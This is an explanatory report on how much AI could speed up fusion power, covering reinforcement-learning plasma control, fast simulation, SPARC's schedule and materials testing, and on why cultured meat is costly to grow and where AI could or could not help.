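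Small differences in the breeding ratio, the number of tritium nuclei made for each one burned, greatly affect the tritium supply. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would gain 2.8 kilograms of tritium a year at a ratio of 1.05, which could eventually start another plant, but would lose the same amount at 0.95. A handful of plants losing tritium at that rate would exhaust the world's stock within a few years.

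The plant must also recover tritium quickly, because most of it passes through the plasma unburned. If 2% burned on each pass, the plant would have to extract, clean and reinject about 7.7 kilograms a day while losing almost none of it. The nuclear reactions are well understood, so this is mainly an engineering problem. However, nobody has run a complete breeding blanket on a fusion machine. The UK Atomic Energy Authority has a programme to test tritium breeding, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined in July 2026 as its first international partner.

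**Maintenance by robots.** Neutrons make the inside of the machine too radioactive for people to enter. At JET, operators used remote-controlled arms to replace thousands of wall tiles. In a power plant, robots would have to cut pipes, lift out blanket sections weighing tens of tonnes, position new ones precisely and weld everything back together without leaks. If the blanket lasted two and a half years and replacing it took six months, the plant could run at most 83% of the time. If replacing it took a year, the limit would be 71%.

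**Cost.** Fusion fuel would be cheap if breeding works, so the price of electricity would depend mainly on the plant's construction cost and how often it runs. Suppose a plant costs $10,000 per kilowatt of electric capacity, which is within the range of recent Western fission reactors, and its owners must earn back 8% of that each year. Construction alone adds 11 cents to each kilowatt-hour if the plant runs 83% of the time, and 18 cents if it runs half the time. Unreliable robots or short-lived walls could therefore make a working reactor unprofitable.

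Laser plants would also need cheap targets, because each shot destroys one. If each shot released 200 MJ, a plant with a gigawatt of fusion power would need five targets a second, or 432,000 a day. Each shot would yield at most 22 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $2 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A target would have to cost a small fraction of that, but NIF's precision-made targets cost vastly more.

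Later plants should be cheaper than the first, but nobody knows by how much. Economists usually assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, with each doubling of the number built. If the learning rate were 20%, roughly what solar panels have achieved, the 32nd fusion plant would cost a third as much as the first. At 5%, it would cost 77% as much.

Fusion plants will probably be nearer the lower figure. Factories make solar panels by the million, whereas workers would assemble a fusion plant largely on site from complicated, specialised parts. Fission plants are built in a similar way, and in the United States and France they became more expensive as more were built. Costs may fall faster for small machines with strong magnets than for anything the size of ITER, because factories could make more of their parts. But even if the reactor were free, the plant would need turbines,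 generators, buildings and a grid connection, and their cost would set a minimum price for the electricity.

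## How much AI could shorten the path to fusion power

AI already helps physicists control and simulate plasmas and design the magnets around them. This saves a lot of engineering and computing time, but most of the years in a fusion project go into building and testing.

### Controlling the plasma

The plasma in a tokamak drifts and stretches, and can hit the wall within milliseconds unless magnetic coils push it back. Engineers traditionally designed separate controllers for its position, current and shape, and had to stop them interfering with each other. Each new plasma shape required a lot of new work.

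Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced all of these with one neural network. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. It worked in three steps:

1. The researchers wrote a scoring rule that rewarded the right current, position and shape, and penalised unsafe states.
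2. The program practised on a simulated tokamak. The team varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance and added delays and measurement noise, so that the network could not rely on the simulator being exactly right.
3. The team loaded the finished network onto TCV, a real tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over after about a tenth of a second. The network then set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second, with no further tuning.

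In the main test, the plasma's edge stayed within about 0.75 centimetres of its target on average, against a goal of 2 centimetres. In another run, the network held a tall, narrow plasma whose vertical drift would otherwise have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds. It also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think older methods could probably have done this too, but with far more work, so the main gain was saving engineers' time.

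The simulator modelled the shape and current of the plasma but not the instabilities inside it. One of the most damaging is the tearing instability, which breaks the magnetic surfaces that hold in the heat. The plasma can then collapse, and even a few collapses could permanently damage a machine the size of ITER.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to address this problem at DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. The controller practised on a model that predicts the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, adjusting the heating power and the plasma's shape. The controller's score was the predicted pressure if the predicted risk stayed below a chosen limit, and negative if the risk exceeded it.

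Under conventional control, a high-pressure plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and collapsed half a second later. With the AI controller and a risk limit of 0.5 or 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the run. With the most cautious limit, 0.2, it tore after 5.5 seconds. The model had predicted the problem 300 milliseconds before the collapse, and the controller tried to cut the heating. But the power was already at a minimum that the engineers had set separately and left out of the training. These are single runs, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

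Researchers have since used reinforcement learning for magnetic control on four tokamaks besides TCV, three of them in China, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026). In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues applied machine learning to shutting a plasma down safely.

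A new power plant would have no past runs on which to train a controller, and its owners could not risk many plasma collapses. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, therefore trained a controller entirely in simulation, for a plasma the size of ITER's. They trained it on up to 4,000 runs of 200 seconds each, about nine days of simulated plasma in total. It had to control both the heat stored in the plasma and the safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. It kept working when the team gave it a biased measurement or switched to a different model of the physics. They have not yet tried it on a real machine.

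### Simulation and design

Turbulence carries heat out of the plasma, and a full simulation of it is too slow to repeat for every design. AI can learn to imitate the simulation. GyroSwin, a model that Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained on such simulations, reduces the computation needed about a thousandfold, but only for a version of the problem with simplified electrons.

Faster simulation is especially useful for stellarators, because their designers must choose thousands of numbers that describe the magnetic field. In *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization*, Churchill, Landreman and colleagues (2026) report that one optimisation took under ten minutes, compared with about 12 hours when the full simulation ran at every step. The resulting design lost 25–50% less heat to turbulence.

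Training the model took more than 200,000 full simulations. At up to ten minutes each, that is nearly four years of work for one chip, but researchers have to do it only once. The design also raised a measure of the heat lost through unevenness in the magnetic field from under 0.00001 to as much as 0.024, because the team had not included this loss in the optimisation. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X aimed for about 0.01. Churchill and colleagues also had AI agents choose which goals and settings to try, which may help catch such omissions.

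The coils must also withstand their own magnetic forces. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization* (Kaptanoglu, 2026) automated much of the coil design and included mechanical stress in the optimisation. Engineers usually check stress after designing the coils, and may then have to start again.

The best-known partnership is between Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC. They had worked together for about four years before they announced it in October 2025, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three uses of AI:

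- a fast plasma simulator, TORAX, so that the company can try out millions of runs before SPARC starts
- a search for the combination of magnet currents, fuel and heating that gives the most fusion energy
- a controller that sweeps the exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot

The announcement quotes a physicist who said TORAX had saved "countless hours", but it gives no measurement of the time saved. Commonwealth Fusion Systems claims in *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* that its AI models run millions of times faster than simulations that take weeks. At that speed, operators could compare a run with the prediction before starting the next one. But nobody can check the predictions against SPARC until it operates.

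Governments are also investing. In September 2026, Britain's fusion agency and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced that they would link their fusion supercomputers (UK Atomic Energy Authority, *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic*, 2026).

### The schedule of one machine

SPARC's history gives a rough idea of how much time better design could save. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018 and published an overview of SPARC's design in 2020. Its first large prototype magnet worked in 2021, and a prototype of a second type worked in 2024 (Shankland). The company had installed the first of 18 main magnets by January 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International's *AI digital twin for SPARC*).

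| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Early 2018 to autumn 2020 | 2.5 |
| First prototype magnet | Autumn 2020 to autumn 2021 | 1 |
| Construction | Autumn 2021 to end of 2026 | 5.25 |
| Commissioning and experiments, up to a gain of 1 | 2027 (projected) | 1 |

The real stages overlapped, and engineers kept designing parts during construction, so the table understates how much thinking the project took. Still, if the 2.5 years of design had taken no time, the project would have lasted 7.25 years instead of 9.75, a speed-up of only 1.3 times by the formula given earlier.

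DeepMind's tools for planning and controlling runs would mostly shorten the last stage. Halving it would save six months. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to connect ARC, the 400-megawatt power plant that follows, to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Optimists have two good replies. Better designs might need fewer prototypes, and robots might build much faster than people do.

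| Scenario for SPARC | Years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes no time | 7.25 | 1.3 times |
| Also no prototype magnet | 6.25 | 1.6 times |
| Also construction 3 times faster | 2.75 | 3.5 times |
| Also construction 10 times faster | 1.5 | 6.4 times |

**Skipping prototypes** is risky. Outside physicists doubted SPARC's magnets more than any other part of it, and the successful magnet test in 2021 led to $1.8 billion of investment. A superintelligence might have been sure from calculation that the magnets would work, but it would still have had to persuade the people paying for them. Skipping SPARC itself and going straight to a power plant would be even riskier, because no magnetic machine has tested the physics of a self-heating plasma.

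**Robot labour** could save more time than anything else in the table. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will speed up in stages, first with AI directing human workers and then with fully automated factories. For the first stage, it estimates that workers could become twice as productive, better-run organisations could triple output, and a larger manual workforce could double it again. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold.

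Ten times the output would not make each project finish ten times sooner. More factories could make all 18 magnets at once, but workers would still have to pour the foundations before installing the magnets, and join and seal everything before cooling and testing the machine. With abundant robots and no waiting for parts or permits, building three times faster seems plausible to me. Building ten times faster would mean finishing SPARC in about six months.

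### Materials that need years of neutrons

AI can suggest new alloys for the reactor wall quickly, and robots could make and test thousands of samples. But each sample has to take as much neutron damage as it would in a power plant. For a wall that should last five years at 2 megawatts per square metre, that is about 100 displacements per atom. A test at the same damage rate also takes five years. If choosing and making the alloy takes another year, perfect AI would shorten the work from six years to five.

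Testing many alloys at once helps somewhat, but the most intense part of a neutron source like IFMIF-DONES is smaller than a litre, so it can hold only small samples. If the first batch fails, the next has to start its irradiation from zero.

The main way round this is accelerated irradiation, in which researchers fire heavy ions at a sample instead of neutrons. A beam that displaces each atom once every 1,000 seconds takes 14 hours to reach 50 displacements per atom, compared with two and a half years for the wall. However, the ions penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the test can't show directly whether a thick piece of steel turns brittle. Ion beams also don't produce the helium that fusion neutrons do, although a second beam can add it.

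The speed is also a problem because many displaced atoms drift back into place, and they have less time to do so when the damage arrives more than a thousand times faster. Heating the sample partly compensates by making the atoms move faster. AI could help work out the right correction for each material, but researchers would have to check it against samples exposed to real fusion neutrons at a normal rate. After a few such checks, they might be able to trust the fast tests for similar alloys.

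A company also does not have to finish these materials tests before it builds a power plant. It could start with a wall that it expects to replace every year or two, and use the plant to test better ones. Slow testing therefore seems more likely to make early fusion power expensive than to prevent it.

### Would a superintelligence choose fusion?

An economy with enough robots to build fusion plants quickly could also build other energy sources quickly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a doubling time of 1.1 years if factories keep their present hours and six months if they run nonstop.

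The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how fast the energy supply could grow with better designs. Its central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. An economy that runs on solar panels can't keep growing faster than its panels replace the energy used to build them. Today's silicon panels take about a year to do this, partly because manufacturers build them to last decades outdoors.

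Binder instead designs a solar panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well, generate electricity. Iron-air batteries store some of it for the night, and aluminium lines carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

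Building the whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average power. One watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder calculates that the system could double every 16 days. The doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days across his four designs, and is about a month with factories like today's.

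At 16 days per doubling, one gigawatt of solar power would grow to 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, in about seven and a half months. The panels would cover about 450,000 square kilometres, the area of Sweden, before allowing for losses in storage and transmission. Even in the scenario where robots build SPARC three times faster, they would need 2.75 years to build that one experimental machine.

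These doubling times are limits on how fast solar power could grow, not Binder's predictions. The calculation assumes abundant robot labour, and making the robots and their chips may be slower than making panels. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have shown that the battery's catalyst lasts hundreds of hours, not a year. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

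The argument for solar over fusion holds even if these figures are far off. If the doubling time were three months instead of 16 days, one gigawatt would still become 18 terawatts in about three and a half years. Binder sets fusion aside in one sentence because it "remains speculative" and would probably take even longer to build than fission plants. The main obstacle is that a large plant produces nothing until it is finished, while each new field of panels can start supplying power the next morning. The energy needed for construction is not the problem, since he finds that nuclear plants, like solar panels, could in principle generate as much energy as it took to build them within days or weeks.

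Fusion would still have uses. Supplying a gigawatt from solar power takes 25 square kilometres or more of panels. A fusion plant would need far less land, which matters where space is short, sunlight is weak or people refuse to have the land covered. Spacecraft far from the Sun can't rely on solar power. If demand rose to thousands of terawatts, panels would cover most of the Earth's land, and fusion would become much more attractive. Until then, a superintelligence might have little reason to build many fusion plants, even if it knew how to build good ones.

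## Why cultured meat is expensive to grow

Restaurants in Singapore have served cultured quail since 2024, but cultured meat still costs far more than farmed chicken. The first cultured hamburger, made in 2013, weighed 140 grams and cost more than $270,000, or more than $870,000 a pound, according to *Preliminary Techno-Economic Assessment of Animal Cell-Based Meat* (Risner, Li and colleagues, 2020). About ten years later, estimates had fallen to tens of dollars a pound, according to *Meating the moment* (McNulty, Stout and Kaplan, 2025).

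### From a few cells to a tonne of paste

A producer starts with a small sample of cells from an animal. Most animal cells stop dividing after a limited number of rounds, so the producer needs a cell line, a population that can keep dividing. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) lists two other requirements. The cells should float in liquid, although muscle cells naturally cling to surfaces, and they should grow without fetal bovine serum, an expensive product made from the blood of unborn calves.

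The growth medium supplies sugar, amino acids, salts and vitamins, along with signalling proteins called growth factors, which make the cells divide.

Animal cells grow badly if they are spread too thinly, so the producer moves them through a series of progressively larger vessels. *Decoding cultured meat manufacturing* (Brenner, Lindermann and colleagues, 2026) models a typical series, which starts with 20 million cells in a flask. The cells pass through six vessels, the last of which holds 20,000 litres, and spend five days in each. After about 26 doublings there are a quadrillion cells, weighing roughly two tonnes. A centrifuge then separates them from the liquid, and the factory washes and chills them.

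The result is a paste, suitable for nuggets, sausages or pâté. A steak also needs a scaffold, an edible structure where the cells can line up and mature into muscle and fat. Oxygen seeps only a fraction of a millimetre into solid tissue, so a thick piece would need channels that act as blood vessels. Most cost estimates cover only the paste, and Vow, the Australian company that makes the quail, produces only paste. Its chief executive, George Peppou, says in AgFunderNews' *The death of cultivated meat has been greatly exaggerated* that the company tried growing structured tissue in its tanks and "the product benefit just isn't there".

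### How many cells a tank can hold

The most influential cost estimate comes from a two-year study by the chemical engineer David Humbird. Open Philanthropy funded the study and, according to The Grocer, also gave $4 million to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat. The funder therefore had no obvious reason to want a pessimistic result.

In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, Humbird (2021) asks how densely cells can grow in a 20,000-litre tank, about the largest that drug companies use for animal cells. He models a cell that weighs 3 nanograms, is 70% water and divides every 24 hours. He bases most of its biology on the hamster cells that drug companies grow, because biologists understand those best.

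In an ordinary cell line, ammonia is the first thing to stop growth. Fast-growing cells consume the amino acid glutamine and release some of its nitrogen as ammonia, which Humbird assumes will inhibit growth at 5 millimoles per litre. In his equations, each gram of new cells leaves behind about 0.95 millimoles of ammonia, so a litre can support only about 5.3 grams of growth. A batch that starts at 1.75 grams per litre can double only twice, to 7 grams per litre. The whole tank would yield little more than 100 kilograms.

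Humbird therefore assumes an improved cell line that makes about one-seventeenth as much ammonia and reaches 110 grams per litre. He chose its metabolism so that ammonia and carbon dioxide would both become a problem at that density. The 110 grams is an estimate of the most that better metabolism could achieve in this tank, and nobody had measured it in a real one. That may be too high, because *Microbial Hydrolysates as Amino Acid Source in Cell Culture Media* (Hoek, Daran and colleagues, 2026) reports that ammonium starts to inhibit growth at 1 to 4 millimoles per litre. If the limit is 2 millimoles per litre, the improved cells could reach only about 44 grams per litre.

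Carbon dioxide limits how densely cells can grow, even with better metabolism, because a cell gives off roughly one molecule of it for every molecule of oxygen it uses. Bubbles have to carry the gas away, but too much bubbling kills cells. Under the usual design rule, a 20-cubic-metre tank gets about 6 litres of gas an hour for each litre of culture. At 110 grams of cells per litre, each litre of culture gives off about half a litre of carbon dioxide an hour, or about 8% of the gas leaving the tank. Growth suffers at about 10%, so the tank can't hold many more cells.

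Larger tanks make this worse. The design rule limits how much gas can pass through each square metre of the tank's cross-section. A tank twice as tall has twice as much liquid above each square metre but no extra gas, so each litre can support only about half as many cells. Humbird finds that 50 cubic metres is the cheapest size. Above that size, the lower cell density outweighs the savings from building bigger tanks.

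Slower-growing cells give off less carbon dioxide per hour, so the tank could hold more of them, but it would not produce more meat. On Humbird's figures, a 20-cubic-metre tank can produce at most about 76 grams of new cells per litre per day.

**Stirring** brings in oxygen, but animal cells have no rigid wall, so eddies as small as a cell can tear them apart. In the formula Humbird uses, doubling the stirring power speeds up oxygen transfer by only 39%.

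**Viscosity** sets the last limit on how densely cells can grow. Once cells fill about a quarter of the liquid, they collide so often that the liquid thickens sharply. Humbird calculates that this happens at 258 grams of cells per litre.

A producer can ease the ammonia and carbon dioxide limits with perfusion, in which fresh medium continually replaces used medium while a filter holds back the cells. The improved cells then reach 195 grams per litre before they run short of oxygen. But the largest available filters can serve a tank of only 2 cubic metres, so a perfusion plant needs 96 small tanks to match 24 large ones.

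### What a kilogram costs

Humbird's cheaper design is a fed-batch plant, in which operators add nutrients as the cells grow and then empty the tank. The plant costs $328 million to build and has 24 tanks of 20 cubic metres, each filled to 16 cubic metres. At 110 kilograms of cells per cubic metre, one batch yields about 1.8 tonnes. For the plant to make 6,800 tonnes a year, each tank must produce a batch every two or three days.

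| Cost per kilogram of wet cells | Fed-batch | Perfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and other main nutrients | $19 | $18 |
| Growth factors | $3 | $3 |
| Filters and other consumables | $1 | $5 |
| Energy and labour | $2 | $3 |
| Construction, maintenance and insurance | $12 | $23 |
| Total | $37 | $51 |

(The perfusion column adds up to $52 because of rounding.)

Amino acids cost the most because manufacturers make many of them only in small amounts for the drug industry. Humbird estimates from existing prices that a tenfold increase in production cuts an amino acid's price by about 73%. To get his $19 figure, he already assumed an industry that makes 100,000 tonnes of cells a year.

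A hydrolysate, which is protein that enzymes have broken down, would be a much cheaper source of amino acids. Soybean hydrolysate at $2 per kilogram of amino acids would cut the fed-batch cost from $37 to $22 per kilogram of cells. Humbird treats $25 as the most that cells could cost for cultured meat to be an affordable occasional food. Mince made from cells at that price would sell for at least $50 a kilogram after processing, distribution and profit.

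The Good Food Institute's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* objects that 100,000 tonnes is only 1.7% of the market for high-end meat and seafood. Producers could sell that much at luxury prices before trying to compete with ordinary meat. This is a reasonable plan for the first factories, but it would replace very little farmed meat.

### Lower estimates, and who paid for them

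Published projections range from $2 to $400,000 a kilogram, according to *Nutrient recovery in cultured meat systems*, largely because they are based on different assumptions about cell density, tank size, growth rate and nutrients. *Entomoculture* describes a 2021 projection by the consultancy CE Delft and the Good Food Institute that fell from $149 to $5.66 a kilogram under optimistic assumptions. *Nutritional, Ethical and Ecological Aspects of Cultured Meat* repeats a figure of $3.43 a pound for the French company Gourmey. Lever VC, which has invested in several producers, says the best companies already make cells for $10–15 a kilogram or less.

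| Who paid for or published the estimate | Cost per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $37–51 | Published engineering calculations |
| CE Delft and the Good Food Institute | $149, falling to $5.66 | Confidential company data |
| Believer Meats, a producer | $13.70 | Laboratory results applied to an imagined plant |
| Lever VC, an investor | $10–15, some below $10 | Confidential company data |
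| Gourmey, a producer | $7.60 | Company figure |

The lowest cost figures come mostly from people who want the industry to succeed. These figures could be right, because companies have the best data, but outsiders can't check most of them.

The Believer Meats estimate is the easiest to examine, because the company, which has since closed, funded a peer-reviewed study. *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken* (Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues, 2024) describes growing chicken cells by perfusion and harvesting them repeatedly for more than 20 days. The cells reached a density of 130 million per millilitre, or about 430 grams per litre, far above Humbird's 258 grams. His viscosity limit is evidently less firm than it looked, at least in a laboratory vessel. *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* (Risner, Negulescu and colleagues, 2024)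 notes that earlier experiments had passed 100 million cells per millilitre only in vessels of about 2 to 10 litres.

Pasitka and colleagues then calculated that a factory with 50,000 litres of tanks could make chicken for $6.20 a pound, about the price of organic chicken. McNulty and colleagues point out that the product would be a mixture of cells and plant protein. SciTechDaily reports that the factory would produce 2.14 million kilograms a year. If all of that were cells, each litre of tank would have to produce about 117 grams a day, which is 50% more than Humbird's carbon dioxide limit allows in a 20,000-litre tank. The factory would need smaller tanks, hardier cells or a lot of plant protein.

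Pasitka's team used a growth medium that cost $0.63 a litre. The chief executive of Meatly, a British pet food company, reported a price of 22 pence a litre in March 2026, according to Moulange and McAuliffe. The American company Clever Carnivore claims $0.07 (eFeedLink, 2025). Lever VC, one of its investors, says that media are now 10 to 30 times cheaper than Humbird thought possible. In reply, Humbird told AgFunderNews that comparing prices per litre is "odious" unless one knows what is in the litre or how many litres it takes to grow a kilogram of cells.

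This objection is serious because diluting a medium lowers its price per litre but not the cost of the meat. Hoek and colleagues cite a calculation that a kilogram of mouse muscle cells takes about 252 grams of amino acids. Brenner and colleagues calculate that four standard laboratory media contain an average of 1.27 grams of amino acids per litre. At that concentration, a kilogram of cells needs about 200 litres, which would cost $125 at $0.63 a litre or $14 at $0.07. With a medium ten times as concentrated, a kilogram would need 20 litres, which would cost $12.50 or $1.40 at the same prices per litre. Lever VC says it has seen the companies' recipes and that they are not diluted, but confidentiality agreements prevent it from publishing them.

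Lever VC also reports densities of 60 to 90 grams per litre, which it presents as better than Humbird expected by comparing them with a limit of 60 grams for tanks bubbled with ordinary air. But Humbird's $37 figure assumes gas that is 90% oxygen and a density of 110 grams per litre, so his plant's output would cost more if the cells reached only 60 to 90 grams.

Humbird estimates that a 20-cubic-metre tank costs $1.5 million installed. Vow says that former SpaceX engineers built one of that size for "well under $1 million" in less than 14 weeks. Moulange and McAuliffe report that Meatly tested a 320-litre tank that cost £12,500, while a typical price can be £250,000.

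These savings are plausible because food factories do not need every feature of a drug factory. In 2020, Risner's team estimated that a food-grade tank of Vow's size would cost $778,000. But tanks account for only about $4 of Humbird's $37 estimate. Even if tanks were free, the cost would be about $33, so producers would have to make the rest of the plant cheaper too.

Brenner and her colleagues at the Technical University of Munich modelled every step of a cultured meat factory, including cleaning. They give no cost per kilogram, but they estimate that a two-tonne batch uses about 59 tonnes of water and nearly 7 tonnes of cleaning solutions. A plant that makes a tenth as much still needs about a quarter of the water, which puts the small local factories that some advocates favour at a disadvantage.

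The model probably understates the nutrients the cells need. Its medium contains 25 kilograms of amino acids and 60 kilograms of protein per batch, but by Humbird's figures, two tonnes of cells contain about 420 kilograms of protein. The factory would therefore need a much richer medium or several times as much of it. The team also took its cell densities from the scientific literature, and nobody has tested them at this scale with cells meant for food.

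### How many tanks the world would need

Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that supplying about 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current tank capacity, if tanks were no more productive than they are now. McKinsey's *Cultivated meat* forecast that the world would produce 531 million tonnes of animal protein that year, so 0.3% is about 1.6 million tonnes. Growing that much would take about 230 of Humbird's fed-batch plants, which would have 5,600 large tanks in total and cost about $77 billion to build.

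The number depends heavily on how much each tank produces. Humbird's plants would need about 150 million litres of tanks, counting the smaller ones that supply them, and Pasitka's about 37 million. Either way, nothing like these factories exists yet. In 2021 the Good Food Institute imagined a cultured-meat factory with 130 tanks of 10,000 litres each. It would have had about ten times the capacity of the largest cell-culture plant ever built, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Cell-based disruption* (2021).

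### Which limits could move

| Limit | Main cause | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia and lactate | Wasteful metabolism | Better cell lines or perfusion |
| Growth factors | Cells need signals to divide | Cells that need fewer, or cheaper production |
| Amino acids | High purity and small-scale production | Hydrolysates and larger factories |
| Carbon dioxide | Bubbles carry away only so much gas | Smaller tanks, or cells that survive harder bubbling |
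| Viscosity | Crowded cells collide | Very little, beyond choosing a denser working limit |
| Contamination | Microbes outgrow animal cells | Fewer openings and better seals, at a cost |

Cell engineering and cheaper inputs could remove a large part of the cost. Vow says its quail cells already need only two growth factors, at low concentrations. Replacing purified amino acids would save much more, but is further from working. Hoek and colleagues find that extracts of yeast and bacteria would supply too little glutamine, cysteine, serine and arginine. Most experiments have also used such extracts to replace serum in small dishes, rather than amino acids in large tanks. Better extracts or engineered microbes could make up the shortfall, and no physical law rules this out.

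Even if all the nutrients and growth factors were free, Humbird's fed-batch cells would cost about $15 a kilogram, slightly more than Pasitka's figure for cultured chicken that could compete with organic meat. Most of that $15 pays for the plant. The physics of gas and stirring limits how much a tank of a given size can produce, so the plant needs more tanks, pipes and floor space. These limits don't rule out cheap meat, and producers can lower the plant's cost by building more cheaply or finding cells that tolerate rougher conditions.

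Sterility is harder to economise on. Bacteria grow well in a warm tank of sugar and amino acids, which has no immune system to stop them. A bacterium that divides once an hour has about 17 million descendants after a day, while the animal cells have only doubled. If each of the six vessels in a series had a 1% chance of contamination, about 6% of batches would fail. A failure in the last tank would waste 1.8 tonnes of cells, worth $65,000 at Humbird's cost per kilogram.

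Humbird therefore puts the tanks in clean rooms, and finds that beyond 24 tanks the clean room grows faster than the volume of the tanks inside it. The factory must also keep out viruses, some of which are small enough to pass through filters that stop bacteria. Vow currently opens its sterile system every day to take a sample, which risks letting microbes in. Its engineers are trying to replace the samples with sensor readings and measurements of the harvested cells.

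## What AI could and could not change for cultured meat

AI could help researchers find less wasteful cells, cheaper growth media and better tanks. It could do much less about the industry's other problems, which are slow approvals, bans, a shortage of money and customers who may not want the product.

Moulange and McAuliffe, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, examined these problems one by one in a June 2026 study. They read academic papers, industry reports and news, interviewed five researchers and industry experts, and asked specialists to check a draft. They say their verdicts are judgements. They describe AI as it stood in April 2026 and look about five years ahead, assuming that nobody builds AGI in that time.

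| Problem | Progress without AI? | Does AI already help? | Could AI help within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell lines and growth media | Some | Partly | Yes |
| Keeping cells healthy in larger tanks | Some | Partly | Yes |
| Matching the taste and texture of meat | Some | No | Yes |
| Producing at a profit | Some | Partly | Partly |
| Cheaper tanks and factories | Some | No | Unclear, probably not |
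| Regulatory approval | No | Partly | Partly |
| Political bans | No | No | Probably not |
| Consumer acceptance | No | No | Unclear |
| Investment | No | No | Unclear, probably not |

AI looks most useful for the problems that were already shrinking without it. The companies that built cheap tanks did so mainly by choosing different materials and sterilisation methods, and Moulange and McAuliffe found no sign that AI was involved.

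### Choosing media and simulating tanks

A growth medium can have dozens of ingredients. With 20 ingredients at three possible concentrations each, there are about 3.5 billion recipes, and a company might be able to afford a few hundred tests. A method called Bayesian optimisation chooses which ones to run:

1. Researchers set limits for each ingredient and decide how to score a recipe. Cells grown per dollar is a better score than growth alone, which would favour expensive recipes.
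2. Robots grow cells in a first batch of very different recipes.
3. A statistical model learns from the results. It predicts the score of each untested recipe and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. The program picks the next batch, which includes some recipes with high predicted scores and some that the model is very unsure about.
5. The robots test these, the model updates its predictions, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

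If each test takes five days, five rounds of 20 recipes take 25 days. The model saves time by reducing the number of recipes the company has to test.

The company Multus runs a system of this kind, and Clever Carnivore gives AI some of the credit for its cheap medium. But each cell line usually needs its own recipe, and a recipe that works for five days in a small dish may fail in a large tank.

Large tanks are difficult because conditions vary from place to place. At the cell density in Humbird's design, cells would use up the oxygen in air-saturated water in about 40 seconds, and a large, gently stirred tank can take longer than that to mix. Some cells may therefore run short of oxygen while others get too much. Engineers can look for such problems in advance with a digital twin:

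1. They calculate how liquid and bubbles would move through the proposed tank.
2. Biologists use small vessels to measure how fast the cells consume oxygen and nutrients, and how they respond when conditions get worse.
3. The program combines the two and follows the cells as they drift around the tank. Machine learning can supply relationships that are too complicated to write down as equations.
4. Engineers try different stirring speeds, temperatures and feeding schedules in the simulation, and build only the most promising design.
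5. They compare the real tank with the prediction, and correct the model before trying a larger size.

Gourmey and the company DeepLife have made a digital twin of bird cells, and Gourmey says the twin is already guiding commercial production. The fifth step is the slow one because companies still have to run a real tank at each new size. A model based on small vessels may not predict how cells behave in conditions they have never been exposed to.

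Moulange and McAuliffe conclude that a lack of open data limits AI in this field more than weak models do. Several experts told them that the modelling would often be fairly straightforward if the data existed. But the experiments are expensive, and companies keep their recipes, cell lines and tank measurements secret, so new companies probably repeat old mistakes. However, when SCiFi Foods went out of business, the Good Food Institute acquired its cattle cell lines and made them available to other researchers.

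The secrecy also makes the study's conclusions less certain. Employees were reluctant to discuss AI, which could mean that their companies hardly use it or treat it as a trade secret.

A superintelligence could direct robots to collect the missing data, though someone would still have to pay for the laboratories. This is one of the easier fields for such work because the relevant cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours. An experiment lasting ten doublings therefore takes 8 to 29 days, and ten in a row would take roughly three to ten months.

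### Approvals and bans

When company leaders at a conference in March 2026 had to choose between fast-track approval, a 100,000-litre tank and far cheaper growth media, most chose fast-track approval. Moulange and McAuliffe estimate that approval takes about two and a half years. If AI halved the time companies spend preparing an application and officials spend reviewing the evidence, it would save 6 to 12 months, or 20–40%. Much of the remaining time goes into queues, politics and decisions that a human official must sign.

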